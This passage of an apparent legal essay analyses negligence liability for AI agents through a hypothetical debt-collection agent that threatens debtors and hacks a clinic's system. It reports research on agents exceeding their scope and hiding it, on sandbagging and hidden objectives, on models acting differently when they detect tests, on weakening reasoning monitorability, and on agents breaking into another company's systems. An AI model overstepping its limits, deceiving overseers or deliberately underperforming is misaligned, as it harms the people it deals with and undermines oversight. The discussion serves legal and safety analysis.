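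Suppose the testers found no threats before release. The firm's lawyers would say that nobody wrote the threats or had seen one, and that training might instead have taught the agent to plead, offer discounts, or call at dinner time. If the harm is described as specifically as "the agent will threaten arrest", it may well have been unforeseeable.

The debtor's lawyers would answer that the firm should have expected an agent rewarded only for recoveries to mistreat debtors in some way. That is hard to deny, because the temptation to abuse debtors was well known long before anyone automated debt collection. The collectors in *George v. Jordan Marsh* allegedly harassed a woman until she had a heart attack, and Congress passed a statute against abusive debt collection in 1977. A firm that trains an agent with the same incentive doesn't need to predict which form the abuse will take for the harm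 to be foreseeable.

Both descriptions are accurate, so a court needs a reason to choose between them. One sensible approach is to ask, for each description, what the firm would have done differently if it had foreseen the harm in those terms. A firm that expected mistreatment could have penalised abusive messages during training, read more transcripts and followed up complaints. Those precautions would have caught threats of arrest along with insults and midnight calls. But a firm that knew only that "AI systems sometimes cause harm" would not have known which precautions to take. That description is also so broad that it would make every injury foreseeable.

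In the case as first described, the testers saw two threats, so the debtor should win this argument even on the narrow description. Her heart attack is a little harder to call foreseeable, because it was very unlikely in any one conversation. But illness brought on by fear is a natural result of frightening people, and the firm was frightening them in large numbers. Courts generally make a careless defendant pay for the full extent of an injury, even if the victim was unusually frail, so her weak heart would not be much of a defence.

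Suppose the agent breaks into a clinic's appointment system while trying to trace a missing debtor. The system crashes, and a patient who owes no money misses urgent treatment. Penalising abusive messages wouldn't have prevented this, and the patient isn't one of the people the firm was supposed to protect from its collectors. A jury could find that the firm was careless towards debtors but not liable to the patient. Her case would be stronger if she could show that firms ought to expect their agents to break into other people's computers.

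### How much care was owed

Foreseeing a harm doesn't oblige a firm to prevent it at any price. The usual way to express this is a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which the federal judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge owner had been careless to leave a barge unattended in New York Harbor, where it broke loose and sank. In Hand's formula, a precaution is owed if

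B < P × L

where B is the burden (the cost of the precaution), P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution would only reduce the risk, the right-hand side should include only the loss it would prevent.

The debt-collection agent makes 1,000 threats a month, or 12,000 a year. Suppose one threat in 10,000 causes a serious injury, and each injury costs $500,000. The expected loss is then 1.2 injuries a year, or $600,000. A transcript review that costs $200,000 a year and halves the threats would prevent $300,000 of that loss, so the firm owes debtors the review. If the review cost $400,000 a year, the firm would not owe it, because it would cost more than the loss it could prevent, even though it would cost less than the total expected loss.

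The formula applies to each further precaution separately. After the first review, the remaining expected loss is $300,000. A second $200,000 review that halved the threats again would reduce that loss by only $150,000, so the firm could reasonably stop after one.

On these figures, each threat causes an average of $50 in serious injuries. A filter that blocks messages mentioning arrest may also block harmless ones. If each harmless message costs the firm $1 to check, the filter is worth having as long as it blocks fewer than 50 of them for each threat it stops. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) makes a similar point about medical scans. Missing a tumour usually does more damage than a false alarm, but too many false alarms make the system useless.

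These calculations need only rough estimates of the rate and the cost, so negligence is easier to apply to opaque systems than fault standards that depend on a person's state of mind.

The rate can be very uncertain, though. The $200,000 review is worthwhile only if the agent makes more than 8,000 threats a year, or about one in every 300 conversations. The testers found 2 threats in 400 transcripts, which suggests a higher rate, but their confidence interval runs from about 1,400 to 43,000 threats a year. The review might therefore save anywhere from $36,000 to $1.1 million.

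That uncertainty is a reason to read more transcripts before deciding. At a minute each, one person could read 8,000 in three to four weeks. If 40 of them contained threats, the interval would narrow to about 0.36–0.68% of conversations, entirely above the break-even rate. A firm that said it couldn't tell whether the review was worth $200,000 would have to explain why it hadn't spent a few thousand dollars to find out.

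The parties may also dispute what counts as a cost. Suppose the review would reduce the firm's income by $250,000 because fewer debtors would be frightened into paying. If a court added that to the $200,000, the total would exceed the $300,000 saved, and the firm would no longer owe the review. But counting the lost income would let the firm use the profits from unlawful threats to justify making them.

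Juries usually get a general instruction about reasonable care and don't do calculations like these. The formula mostly helps lawyers structure their arguments. It also leaves out harm that negligence law doesn't normally compensate, such as the fear felt by the thousands of debtors who never became ill.

### When even the builders were surprised

Bathaee argues that foreseeability tests, like intent tests, fail for opaque systems, because machine learning finds patterns that people can't visualise and solutions that would never occur to them. He asks how a "reasonable person" could have foreseen what a system would do if the people who built it couldn't.

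The most common view is that foreseeability doesn't require predicting the exact failure. Gabriel Weil, writing on proximate cause, thinks courts should ask whether a developer could reasonably have anticipated the general type of risk, even if nobody could have anticipated the specific harm. Herbosch thinks existing law already works this way. It is well known that AI agents make mistakes, and the harm those mistakes can do is usually clear from the agent's task. For example, a self-driving car can hit something, and a diagnostic program can misread a scan.

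*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) gives the most careful version of this answer. It separates three things that a court might want to be foreseeable: the category of harm, the specific risk and the person harmed. Its best example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move so strange that one expert took it for a mistake, but it was still playing Go. Calling in a bomb threat to avoid losing would have been unpredictable in a different sense, because it would have been outside the game altogether.

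By this standard, most AI errors are foreseeable. Misdiagnosis, for example, is the sort of harm one would expect from a medical program. But Selbst thinks a practical problem remains, at least for the people who use these tools. A doctor can foresee that her program will sometimes be wrong, but she may have no way to tell whether it is wrong about the patient in front of her. If using the program was reasonable, a court can hold her liable for all of its errors or for none. He suspects that courts will choose none and treat the errors as "functionally" unforeseeable.

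This is a strong argument about the doctor but a weaker one about the developer. The doctor sees one patient at a time, while the developer can test the program on 100,000 scans and count the errors. Similarly, no employee at the debt-collection firm could have stepped in during the call that led to the heart attack, but the manager could have delayed the release or withdrawn the agent in any later month. Herbosch says that where nobody can check an agent's individual outputs, courts should look mainly at the decisions to start and to continue using it.

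The argument from categories relies on software having a limited job. Selbst wrote in 2020 that every AI product on the market had a specified purpose, and he expected more trouble if that changed. Even in 2025, Herbosch described current systems as limited to specific tasks, and warned that the category of harm might become unpredictable as agents grew more autonomous. That assumption is no longer safe now that general-purpose agents browse the web, write code and spend their users' money. AlphaGo could only choose moves in a game, but an agent that collects debts by any means it can find might do something comparable to a player calling in the bomb threat.

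Selbst noticed that unpredictability could also help claimants. If everyone knows that a system might do almost anything, a court could decide that almost anything it does is foreseeable. Taken literally, that would bring negligence close to strict liability. A better approach is to look at what systems of this kind have done before.

### Which failures are now known

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May by the evaluation group METR, assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to some nonpublic information. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without people knowing.

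METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope and by what it did to avoid detection. In 25 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived someone. In 5, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

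For the four companies that took part, it would now be very difficult to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to exceed its instructions and hide the fact. The finding about monitoring also matters for the Hand formula, because it suggests that a fairly ordinary precaution would have caught these failures. (There is an obvious selection effect here, since an agent that did erase its tracks might never have reached the list.)

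The evidence is less useful against the debt-collection firm. The incidents show that agents sometimes break rules to complete a task, which makes it more plausible that one would break into a clinic's computers, but they don't show that agents threaten debtors. A small firm that buys an agent may never have heard of METR, although a jury could decide that a reasonable firm would find out about well-publicised failures before giving an agent 200,000 conversations a month. A firm that released its agent in 2024 is also entitled to be judged by what people knew then.

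Negligence law normally adapts to new technology as accidents happen, people learn which ones to expect, and juries come to think that a reasonable person would have taken precautions. Selbst doubts that this will work as well for AI, for three reasons.

Companies treat their data and test results as trade secrets, so outsiders don't learn how the systems fail. An expert witness from one company may know little about how another built its model. The tobacco industry similarly kept its research on the harms of smoking to itself for years.

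His second reason is that failures may not form patterns. Two copies of an AI system can behave differently if each learns from local data, whereas two cars from the same factory have much the same faults. This seems less of a problem than it did in 2020, because many products now use one of a few general models and may share its faults. But a firm that fine-tunes a model with its own reward, as the debt-collection firm did, can still create a fault that no other product has.

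The third is speed. Developers may have moved on to a new generation of systems before courts work out what reasonable care means for the previous one. METR's assessment covered agents in use in February and March 2026, and the companies have since released more capable ones. A lawsuit over an injury that spring could easily take until 2029 to reach a jury.

Selbst suggests that governments could speed things up by encouraging companies to disclose and pool information about failures, and by supporting rewards for outsiders who discover harmful behaviour. METR's list is a modest version of the public repository of failures he had in mind. Four competing companies cooperated with the assessment behind it, which is a reason to be somewhat more optimistic than he was. But companies may stop cooperating if they expect such disclosures to be used as evidence against them.

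### Opacity as a design choice

Unlike Bathaee and his critics, Abungu argues that developers shouldn't benefit from an opaque system's unpredictability, because they chose it. Abungu doesn't argue that opaque systems are more predictable than they look.

The argument relies on the idea of abstraction, which Abungu takes from earlier work by Selbst and two colleagues. An engineer who designs a coffee machine defines it as something that turns water and beans into coffee, and ignores where the beans come from. Any technical design leaves things out in this way, and somebody decides what to leave out. Developers could use decision trees or rule-based systems, which people can read, but they mostly choose large neural networks because those are more accurate and can do more. They also choose reinforcement learning, which lets the model find its own way to earn the reward. Opacity and autonomy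 therefore result from decisions to put performance first.

Abungu considers three objections. The first is that unpredictability is inherent in such complex systems and has little to do with abstraction. Abungu finds this partly persuasive, but replies that building a complex system is itself a form of abstraction, and that developers who ignore known risks are making a choice. The second is that AI companies spend a lot of money on interpretability research, so they can hardly have ignored the problem. Abungu regards that research as an attempt to fix a problem the companies created by putting accuracy first. The third is that the whole industry builds models this way, which suggests that the practice is reasonable. Abungu answers that courts have often found an industry's customs careless.

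The reply about custom is sound, but a more serious difficulty is that the transparent alternatives are less accurate and less capable, as Abungu concedes. Nobody has built a decision tree that can hold a conversation or write software as well as a large language model. A developer could say that the choice was between an opaque model and no comparable model. In the Hand formula, the burden of choosing the transparent design would then include the lost benefits of the more capable model. Herbosch notes a similar problem in product liability, where a claimant may have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A design without the advantages of AI may not qualify.

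Abungu has shown that opacity is deliberate, but not that it is careless, which depends heavily on the task. A hospital that needs software to read scans better than any radiologist may have to accept that nobody can fully explain the results. A debt collector could manage with a program that chooses from 50 messages approved by a lawyer. The collector might recover less money, but the program couldn't generate a threat.

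The argument works better when it is used only to change the rules on duty, as Abungu uses it. In states that presume a duty, Abungu would have judges refuse one on policy grounds only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security. Abungu proposes a larger change for states whose judges examine the particular facts, where a developer would owe a duty to anyone who suffers personal injury because of the "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" of its autonomous agent.

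Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and he dies. Under the fact-specific approach, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated how its planning software would interact with the hospital's data, and might win before trial. Under Abungu's category, the family could answer that argument by showing only that a malfunction had caused a personal injury. They would still have to persuade a jury that the developer was careless and that the death was close enough to the risks it should have guarded against.

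Gregory Keating and Dilan Esper, whose work on duty Abungu discusses, worry that liability for unforeseeable harm achieves little, because nobody can take precautions against something they can't foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability would remain at the later stages, and that the rule might encourage developers to choose more transparent designs. That is fair, but "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" covers nearly every way an agent could hurt someone, so foreseeability would rarely matter at the duty stage. That may be no great loss, since the third Restatement recommends removing it from that stage for every kind of case, and Arizona and Wisconsin have done so.

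The proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers. The frightened woman who has a heart attack could use it against the debt-collection firm because that firm trained its own agent, but not against a firm that had bought one. A debtor who only lost money couldn't use it.

### Letting the failure itself count as evidence

A claimant who establishes that the firm owed her a duty of care must still produce some evidence that it was careless, or the judge will end the case before it reaches the jury. Ramakrishnan thinks this is too demanding when a model does something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to kill himself. Under the malfunction rule he proposes, proof of that behaviour would be enough to get her case to the jury, without expert witnesses or internal documents. The jury would then be allowed, but not required, to find for her.

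The rule has precedents. Under the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer carelessness from an accident that doesn't normally happen when people are careful. Many states have a similar rule for products that obviously malfunction. Some versions of the doctrine require that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, but Ramakrishnan thinks this requirement is of little help in distinguishing careful developers from careless ones. He suggests that a court could define a malfunction as conduct that would have been a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a human had done it, or as conduct that violated a clear expectation of safety.

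He expects that most victims of such failures could find evidence of carelessness if they looked hard enough. But looking is expensive, which reduces what they can get in a settlement and may stop them from suing at all. Experts are also scarce. Many independent testers used to work for the big AI companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to their models.

A threat to arrest someone over a consumer debt would probably count as a malfunction under either definition. The debtor could play the recording and offer no other evidence of breach. The firm could respond with evidence of its testing, which a jury might accept. Under a stronger version of the rule, which Ramakrishnan also mentions, the firm would have to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

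A single bad output may not be good evidence of carelessness, however, because even a very careful developer can't rule out rare failures. The strength of the evidence depends on how much care reduces the rate of such outputs. Suppose, for illustration, that careful and careless firms hold equal numbers of conversations, and that careless firms' agents make threats in 1 conversation out of 200. If careful firms' agents do so in 1 out of 20,000, only about 1% of threats come from careful firms, and a jury could safely infer carelessness from a threat. But if careful firms can only get the rate down to 1 in 300, about 40% of threats come from them, and a threat alone proves very little.

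Care probably makes a large difference for crude failures such as threats of arrest, because a filter or a search of the transcripts would catch most of them. This supports Ramakrishnan's decision to limit the rule to plainly flawed behaviour. The rule would be much less reliable for subtle errors that good testing often misses, unless better tools could reveal them in advance.

### Fear and money without physical injury

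The malfunction rule doesn't help someone to whom the firm owed no duty. Most of the debtors the agent threatened were frightened or paid money they didn't owe, but didn't have heart attacks. Negligence law seldom compensates fright or financial loss on its own.

Ramakrishnan uses a hypothetical to illustrate the rule that people have no general duty to protect strangers from financial loss. A famous stock trader also trains parrots, and one of them escapes and starts making plausible remarks about the market. Someone buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses money. She can't sue the trader, even if he should have foreseen all of this. Existing law gives no clear reason to treat a developer whose chatbot defrauds people any differently.

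Ramakrishnan thinks that if courts created a general duty not to cause such losses, it would cover far too much. A duty not to cause severe distress might make a company liable for retiring a chatbot that its users had grown attached to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A duty not to enable fraud might make a programmer liable for teaching a teenager to code if the teenager later used those skills to cheat people.

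His solution is a duty to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. This is still negligence, so the claimant must show that the developer was careless, and nobody has to decide whether the agent had intentions. The comparison with a human wrongdoer only determines which losses count.

He gives several reasons for the new duty. Leading developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and those governments may have held off regulating partly because of the promises. Courts have created new torts before when the law fell too far behind ordinary ideas of right and wrong, as they did with invasion of privacy. They have also been more willing to protect people from financial loss when those people depend heavily on the defendant. And a developer is more closely connected to its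 agent's frauds than the programmer is to the teenager's, because it made the agent and its tendency to deceive.

The best support in recent case law is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, even though the loss was purely financial. The majority stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, that this employee was likely to commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that developers are in a similar position because researchers have already seen advanced models deceive people in tests.

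Not all of these reasons apply to every defendant. A debt-collection firm that trains its own agent has probably made no promises to governments. But it made the agent, and its testers had seen the agent threaten people, so its position is much like that of a bank that had reason to distrust its employee.

The comparison is harder to apply when the wrong depends on a state of mind. The chatbot that gives out the wrong refund policy could again be compared either to a liar or to an honest employee with a misprinted manual. Ramakrishnan describes conduct that would be fraudulent in a human "with the requisite mental state". If a court always assumed that mental state, almost any costly falsehood could trigger the duty, and the limit he wanted would largely disappear. The court might do better to ask whether the falsehood helped the agent achieve its goal, which would distinguish a salesman's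 lie from a misprint.

Threats of arrest are easier to classify. A human collector who made them would be very unlikely to persuade a jury that a misprinted manual was to blame. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, a debtor who lost only a few nights' sleep could therefore have a claim if the threat was outrageous enough and her distress severe enough. Her damages would be small, but there might be 12,000 such debtors a year.

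## Whether interpretability tools change what was foreseeable

A firm can find threats of arrest by searching its transcripts, but some faults are harder to see. For example, the debt-collection agent might also have learned to push harder when a debtor sounds confused. Each call would look ordinary by itself, so testers could read thousands of transcripts without noticing the pattern. The firm could later say that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

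Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might weaken that defence. A claimant could argue as follows:

1. A tool existed that would have revealed the tendency before release.
2. The firm could have used it at a reasonable cost.
3. A reasonable developer would have used it.
4. So a court should treat the firm as knowing what the tool would have shown.

The conclusion is a claim about constructive knowledge, or what a reasonable person in the firm's place would have found out. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) defends a general version of this claim. It argues that how much anyone can foresee about a model depends largely on how diligently its creators study it, and that the creators currently have the least incentive to do so. Rane doesn't expect interpretability research to explain all models at once, and compares its explanations to nutrition labels, which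 differ from one brand to the next.

### How the tools work

As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone who has the model's weights can record the activations, but working out what they mean is hard.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. The firm could collect 1,000 calls with confused debtors and 1,000 with other debtors, record the activations *a* in each, and find weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the score *w·a + b* high for the first group and low for the second. The probe can then score new calls. It costs little, but the firm has to know what it is looking for, and a high score shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the agent uses it.

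A sparse autoencoder doesn't need the fault to be named in advance. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a pattern, called a feature, and each *f* is its strength. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "speaker sounds confused". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a feature can have a sensible name without doing what the name suggests. Features with harmless names can also contribute to deception.

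An attribution graph traces a single output. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute, then draw arrows showing how much each feature contributed to later features and to the final words. They can check an arrow by suppressing the feature it starts from in the real model and seeing whether the output changes. A graph might show that signs of confusion made the agent more insistent during one call. It wouldn't show how often this happens, and the substitute may produce the same words through different steps than the model does.

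### Searching for faults that somebody planted

Nobody has a full list of the faults in an ordinary model, so it is hard to tell how many a tool has missed. Researchers get around this by planting a fault and asking other people to find it.

In an Anthropic exercise published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed the scoring programs used in training would reward, even where users would not want it. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

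The successful teams could use interpretability tools, but they could also search the training data, which included documents about the scoring programs' quirks. The exercise is therefore good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence that looking at activations does.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the tools more directly. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

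With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best addition was a second AI model that wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, which raised the figure to 58.0% without looking inside the target. Internal tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made results slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing. One internal method, which adjusts a model's activations to make it more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because models confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued them.

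Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. In one of several models that were secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. But simply writing part of the model's reply for it revealed the scepticism 15 times. In another case, the autoencoder picked out features about programming contests, which were close to the model's hidden fault of faking solutions to coding problems, but the investigator then asked generic coding questions and missed the fault.

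The ten guesses matter for the legal argument because a firm that had paid for such an audit would have received ten suspicions, most of them probably wrong. The firm could have tested each one by ordinary means, so the audit would still have been useful, but it falls short of a tool that "would have revealed" the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the planted faults may also have been easier to find than faults that arise during normal training. However, their investigator was a fairly small 2025 model, and a stronger one might do better.

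Internal tools look most promising where a model's behaviour in tests is misleading. Barez and colleagues cite models with a hidden trigger that ordinary safety tests missed but that left a detectable trace in the activations. Anthropic has used such tools on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to its 2025 system card (a safety report published with a model), the model misbehaved somewhat more often when Anthropic suppressed activations linked to recognising a test. A developer that looked only at the normal test results would have judged the model too favourably.

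Methods of detecting "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test, have a mixed record. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the results of a game that tested ten of them. The investigators couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Extra training brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved some honest models, which created false alarms.

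So the first premise may be true of a particular fault, but a claimant needs evidence that this tool finds this kind of fault in this kind of model.

### Reading what the model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can have a person or another program read it. This takes much less work than examining activations and needs no special skill. Written reasoning also affects how well outsiders can audit a model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models with planted biases on medical questions and measured how often each model's written reasoning openly used its bias. That frequency had a correlation of 0.79 with how often an auditor without internal access found the bias.

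Written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from the UK institute's pre-release tests of leading models that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

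This increases the need for internal tools but doesn't improve them. It also raises a new question about care, because some changes to a model's architecture improve its unwritten reasoning. A developer that makes such a change gives up a safeguard for capability. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that developers shouldn't make that trade. A court might at least ask what the developer used to replace the safeguard.

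### A fault that surprised the experts

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in early 2025 that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a set of selected questions, it gave answers like these about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, the effect disappeared.

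The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising each result would be on a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in. The respondents found the real results highly surprising.

That survey is unusually good evidence about foreseeability, because its respondents didn't know what had happened. A developer whose model went wrong in this way in 2024 could point to it and say that even specialists hadn't expected the result. That defence would be very weak now. The work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, and by mid-2025 an OpenAI team had used sparse autoencoders to find features that helped distinguish affected models from unaffected ones.

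In 2024, the engineer who kept 300 recordings of threatening calls in the debt-collection agent's training data could have expected threats, but probably not that the agent would encourage a debtor to steal from her employer. By late 2026, a careful engineer would know that training on one kind of wrongdoing can produce other kinds, and would test for them. He could learn this by keeping up with published research, without using an interpretability tool.

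### The tugs without radios

A firm might answer that hardly anyone in its industry looks inside models. The classic reply comes from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio forecasts had warned of bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. One of the masters said he would have put into harbour if he had heard the forecast.

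Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held that this was no excuse. An industry's custom is often a good measure of reasonable care, but a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and courts make the final decision about what care requires.

The case supports the claimant's third premise, but Hand relied on facts that may be missing here. Radio sets were cheap and reasonably reliable, and a master who heard a gale forecast knew what to do about it. Interpretability tools are less reliable, and a list of ten suspicions is harder to act on than a storm warning.

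Automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning is a closer match. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report, quoted by the blogger Henry (2026) in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the company's present monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That system wasn't monitoring those agents. If OpenAI could have had it running in July, the comparison with the tugs counts against the company. If OpenAI built it afterwards, a claimant would have to show that something similar was already available.

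Henry also searched METR's 91-page report on the incident and found no mention of activations or interpretability. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and couldn't query the main model involved. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whom Henry quotes, said in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting as agents over long periods. The models in the incident were of this kind, so it would be unfair to infer from the report that OpenAI should have examined their activations.

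Custom can also develop quickly. If several leading developers routinely report internal examinations, a competitor that skips them will have to explain why. That pressure would fall mainly on large developers. A court seems unlikely to require a small debt-collection firm to do what Anthropic does, unless the firm could hire somebody to do it at a sensible price. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest proposes putting the burden on developers more directly, by requiring them to show that their systems are technically robust.

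### What an audit is worth

The threats in the debt-collection case cause an expected $600,000 of serious injuries a year. Suppose an internal audit costs $150,000 and has a 60% chance of finding the fault that causes them. If the firm repairs what it finds, the audit prevents an expected $360,000 of harm in its first year, so under the Hand formula the firm should buy it.

That figure depends on how likely the audit is to find the fault, and the audit stops being worthwhile if that chance falls below 25%. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, the average success rate across the tools was 22.2%, although those audits were automated and must have cost far less.

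The calculation also assumes that the agent has a fault, which the firm doesn't know in advance. If the chance of a fault is 40%, the expected benefit falls to $144,000. False alarms reduce it by another $12,000 on average if the audit wrongly flags 20% of sound agents and each false alarm costs $100,000 in delay and extra testing.

| Assumptions | Expected benefit | After the $150,000 fee |
|---|---|---|
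| The fault certainly exists | $360,000 | +$210,000 |
| 40% chance of a fault | $144,000 | −$6,000 |
| 40% chance of a fault, with false alarms | $132,000 | −$18,000 |
| The same, if the agent runs for two years | $276,000 | +$126,000 |
| The fault exists, but testers read 400 transcripts first | About $48,000 | About −$102,000 |

The last row is the most important for a court. Testers who read 400 transcripts have an 87% chance of seeing a threat, so the audit helps only in the remaining 13% of cases. This assumes that the two methods miss faults independently. A firm that has done proper behavioural testing may therefore have no duty to run an internal audit for a fault as crude as threats of arrest. If the fault were one that transcripts don't show, such as pressing confused debtors harder, reading transcripts would add little and the audit would keep most of its value.

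Computing costs matter too. Barez and colleagues report that training one kind of readable substitute for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours on a specialised processor. A commercial developer could afford that at a few dollars an hour, but Barez and colleagues consider the method impractical for the largest models. So the premise about reasonable cost may hold for the debt-collection firm's small agent but not for the general-purpose model behind ChatGPT.

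It may also fail for a deployer that rents its model. Like Anthropic's fourth team, such a firm doesn't have the weights. It can test the model's behaviour and ask the developer for audit results, but a court can't reasonably treat it as knowing what only the developer could have seen.

### From what a test would show to what a firm knew

If the premises hold, American product cases support the conclusion. Mukherjee and Chang quote a 1998 decision that "[a] seller is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal". They also quote the 1973 asbestos case *Borel*, which held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, so an asbestos maker couldn't plead ignorance of dangers that specialists had written about. A court may likewise treat a developer that has never heard of emergent misalignment as if it had read the research.

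A court treats the firm as knowing what reasonable testing would have shown, and reasonable testing may not include every test that was technically possible.

Mukherjee and Chang would extend the idea to the AI system itself, arguing that a developer can't credibly call an outcome unforeseeable if the system it built could have predicted it. This goes too far for general-purpose models, which can describe almost any disaster if asked. But a narrower version is sensible. Before release, the debt-collection firm could have asked a chatbot, for a few cents, what an agent rewarded only for money might do to debtors. The chatbot would very likely have mentioned threats. That wouldn't show that this agent makes threats, but it would be a good reason to check.

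Constructive knowledge is enough for negligence, but it can't establish actual knowledge or recklessness. However good interpretability tools become, a careless manager can't be treated as having known what an audit would have shown if nobody ran it, unless she was wilfully blind.

The claimant may still win even if no tool could have found the fault. Gabriel Weil thinks negligence law is of little use where a model fails in ways that current science can't predict or prevent, because the developer didn't neglect any precaution it should have taken. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug with actual or constructive knowledge that the drug is too harmful for anyone to use. That argument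 is strong for a model with serious known dangers, but much weaker for a useful product with a small chance of an unknown fault.

### Warning, cause and state of mind

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes between auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating it after an incident. A court can similarly use a finding from an interpretability tool for different purposes, and the purpose determines how reliable the finding needs to be.

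Before release, an audit finding is a warning, and it can be useful even if such findings are often wrong. On the figures above, a warning from the audit would raise the probability of a fault from 40% to about 67%. A manager who read that result and released the agent without another check would be ignoring a substantial risk, which points to recklessness. This would be true even if the auditor explained the mechanism incorrectly or not at all.

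Using a tool to establish the cause of an injury afterwards requires much more evidence. Suppose an expert shows that a feature named "intimidation" was active during the call that preceded the heart attack. The feature might have caused the threat, or it might activate whenever anyone talks about police. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between the claim and the evidence, which bears on a different question. The expert would be more convincing if suppressing the feature stopped the threats without changing the rest of the agent's behaviour. If the dispute is about whether the reward was to blame, retraining the agent with a different reward would be better still.

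Often, though, the claimant doesn't need to prove which features were active. She has a recording of the threat and can show that a filter would have blocked it.

An interpretability report in the firm's files can be evidence of what its people knew, depending on who read it, when, and whether they understood it. A chart that labels feature 20,417 "coercive language" might alarm the engineer who made it but mean nothing to the manager who approved the release, so the chart alone can't establish the manager's state of mind.

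### Knowing where to look

Once people know that something happened, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about a quarter thought the risk justified it. Other participants received similar information but also learned that the city had declined the precaution and a flood had followed. More than half of them found the city negligent.

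Interpretability tools could make this bias worse, because they are much easier to use once someone knows what went wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues observed that checking whether evidence fits a hypothesis is easy, while finding the right hypothesis among a huge number is hard. An expert who knows that the agent mistreated confused people can search millions of features for "confusion", find one and show it to the jury. Before release, that feature would have been one of thousands with slightly worrying names, but in court it will look as though the warning was there all along.

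A blind audit would be fairer. The parties could give the agent to several auditors who know nothing of the injury, with the budget and tools available at release, and count how many find the fault. If 12 out of 16 find it, the claimant has good evidence that a reasonable audit would have caught it, while a count of only one would be good evidence for the firm that it wouldn't. The auditors would have to avoid using any AI model whose training data included the case, and the firm would need to have kept the version of the agent that caused the harm.

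This would replace an expert's impression of what was obvious with a measured rate, but it wouldn't settle whether the firm should have bought the audit.

### Getting the evidence before a jury

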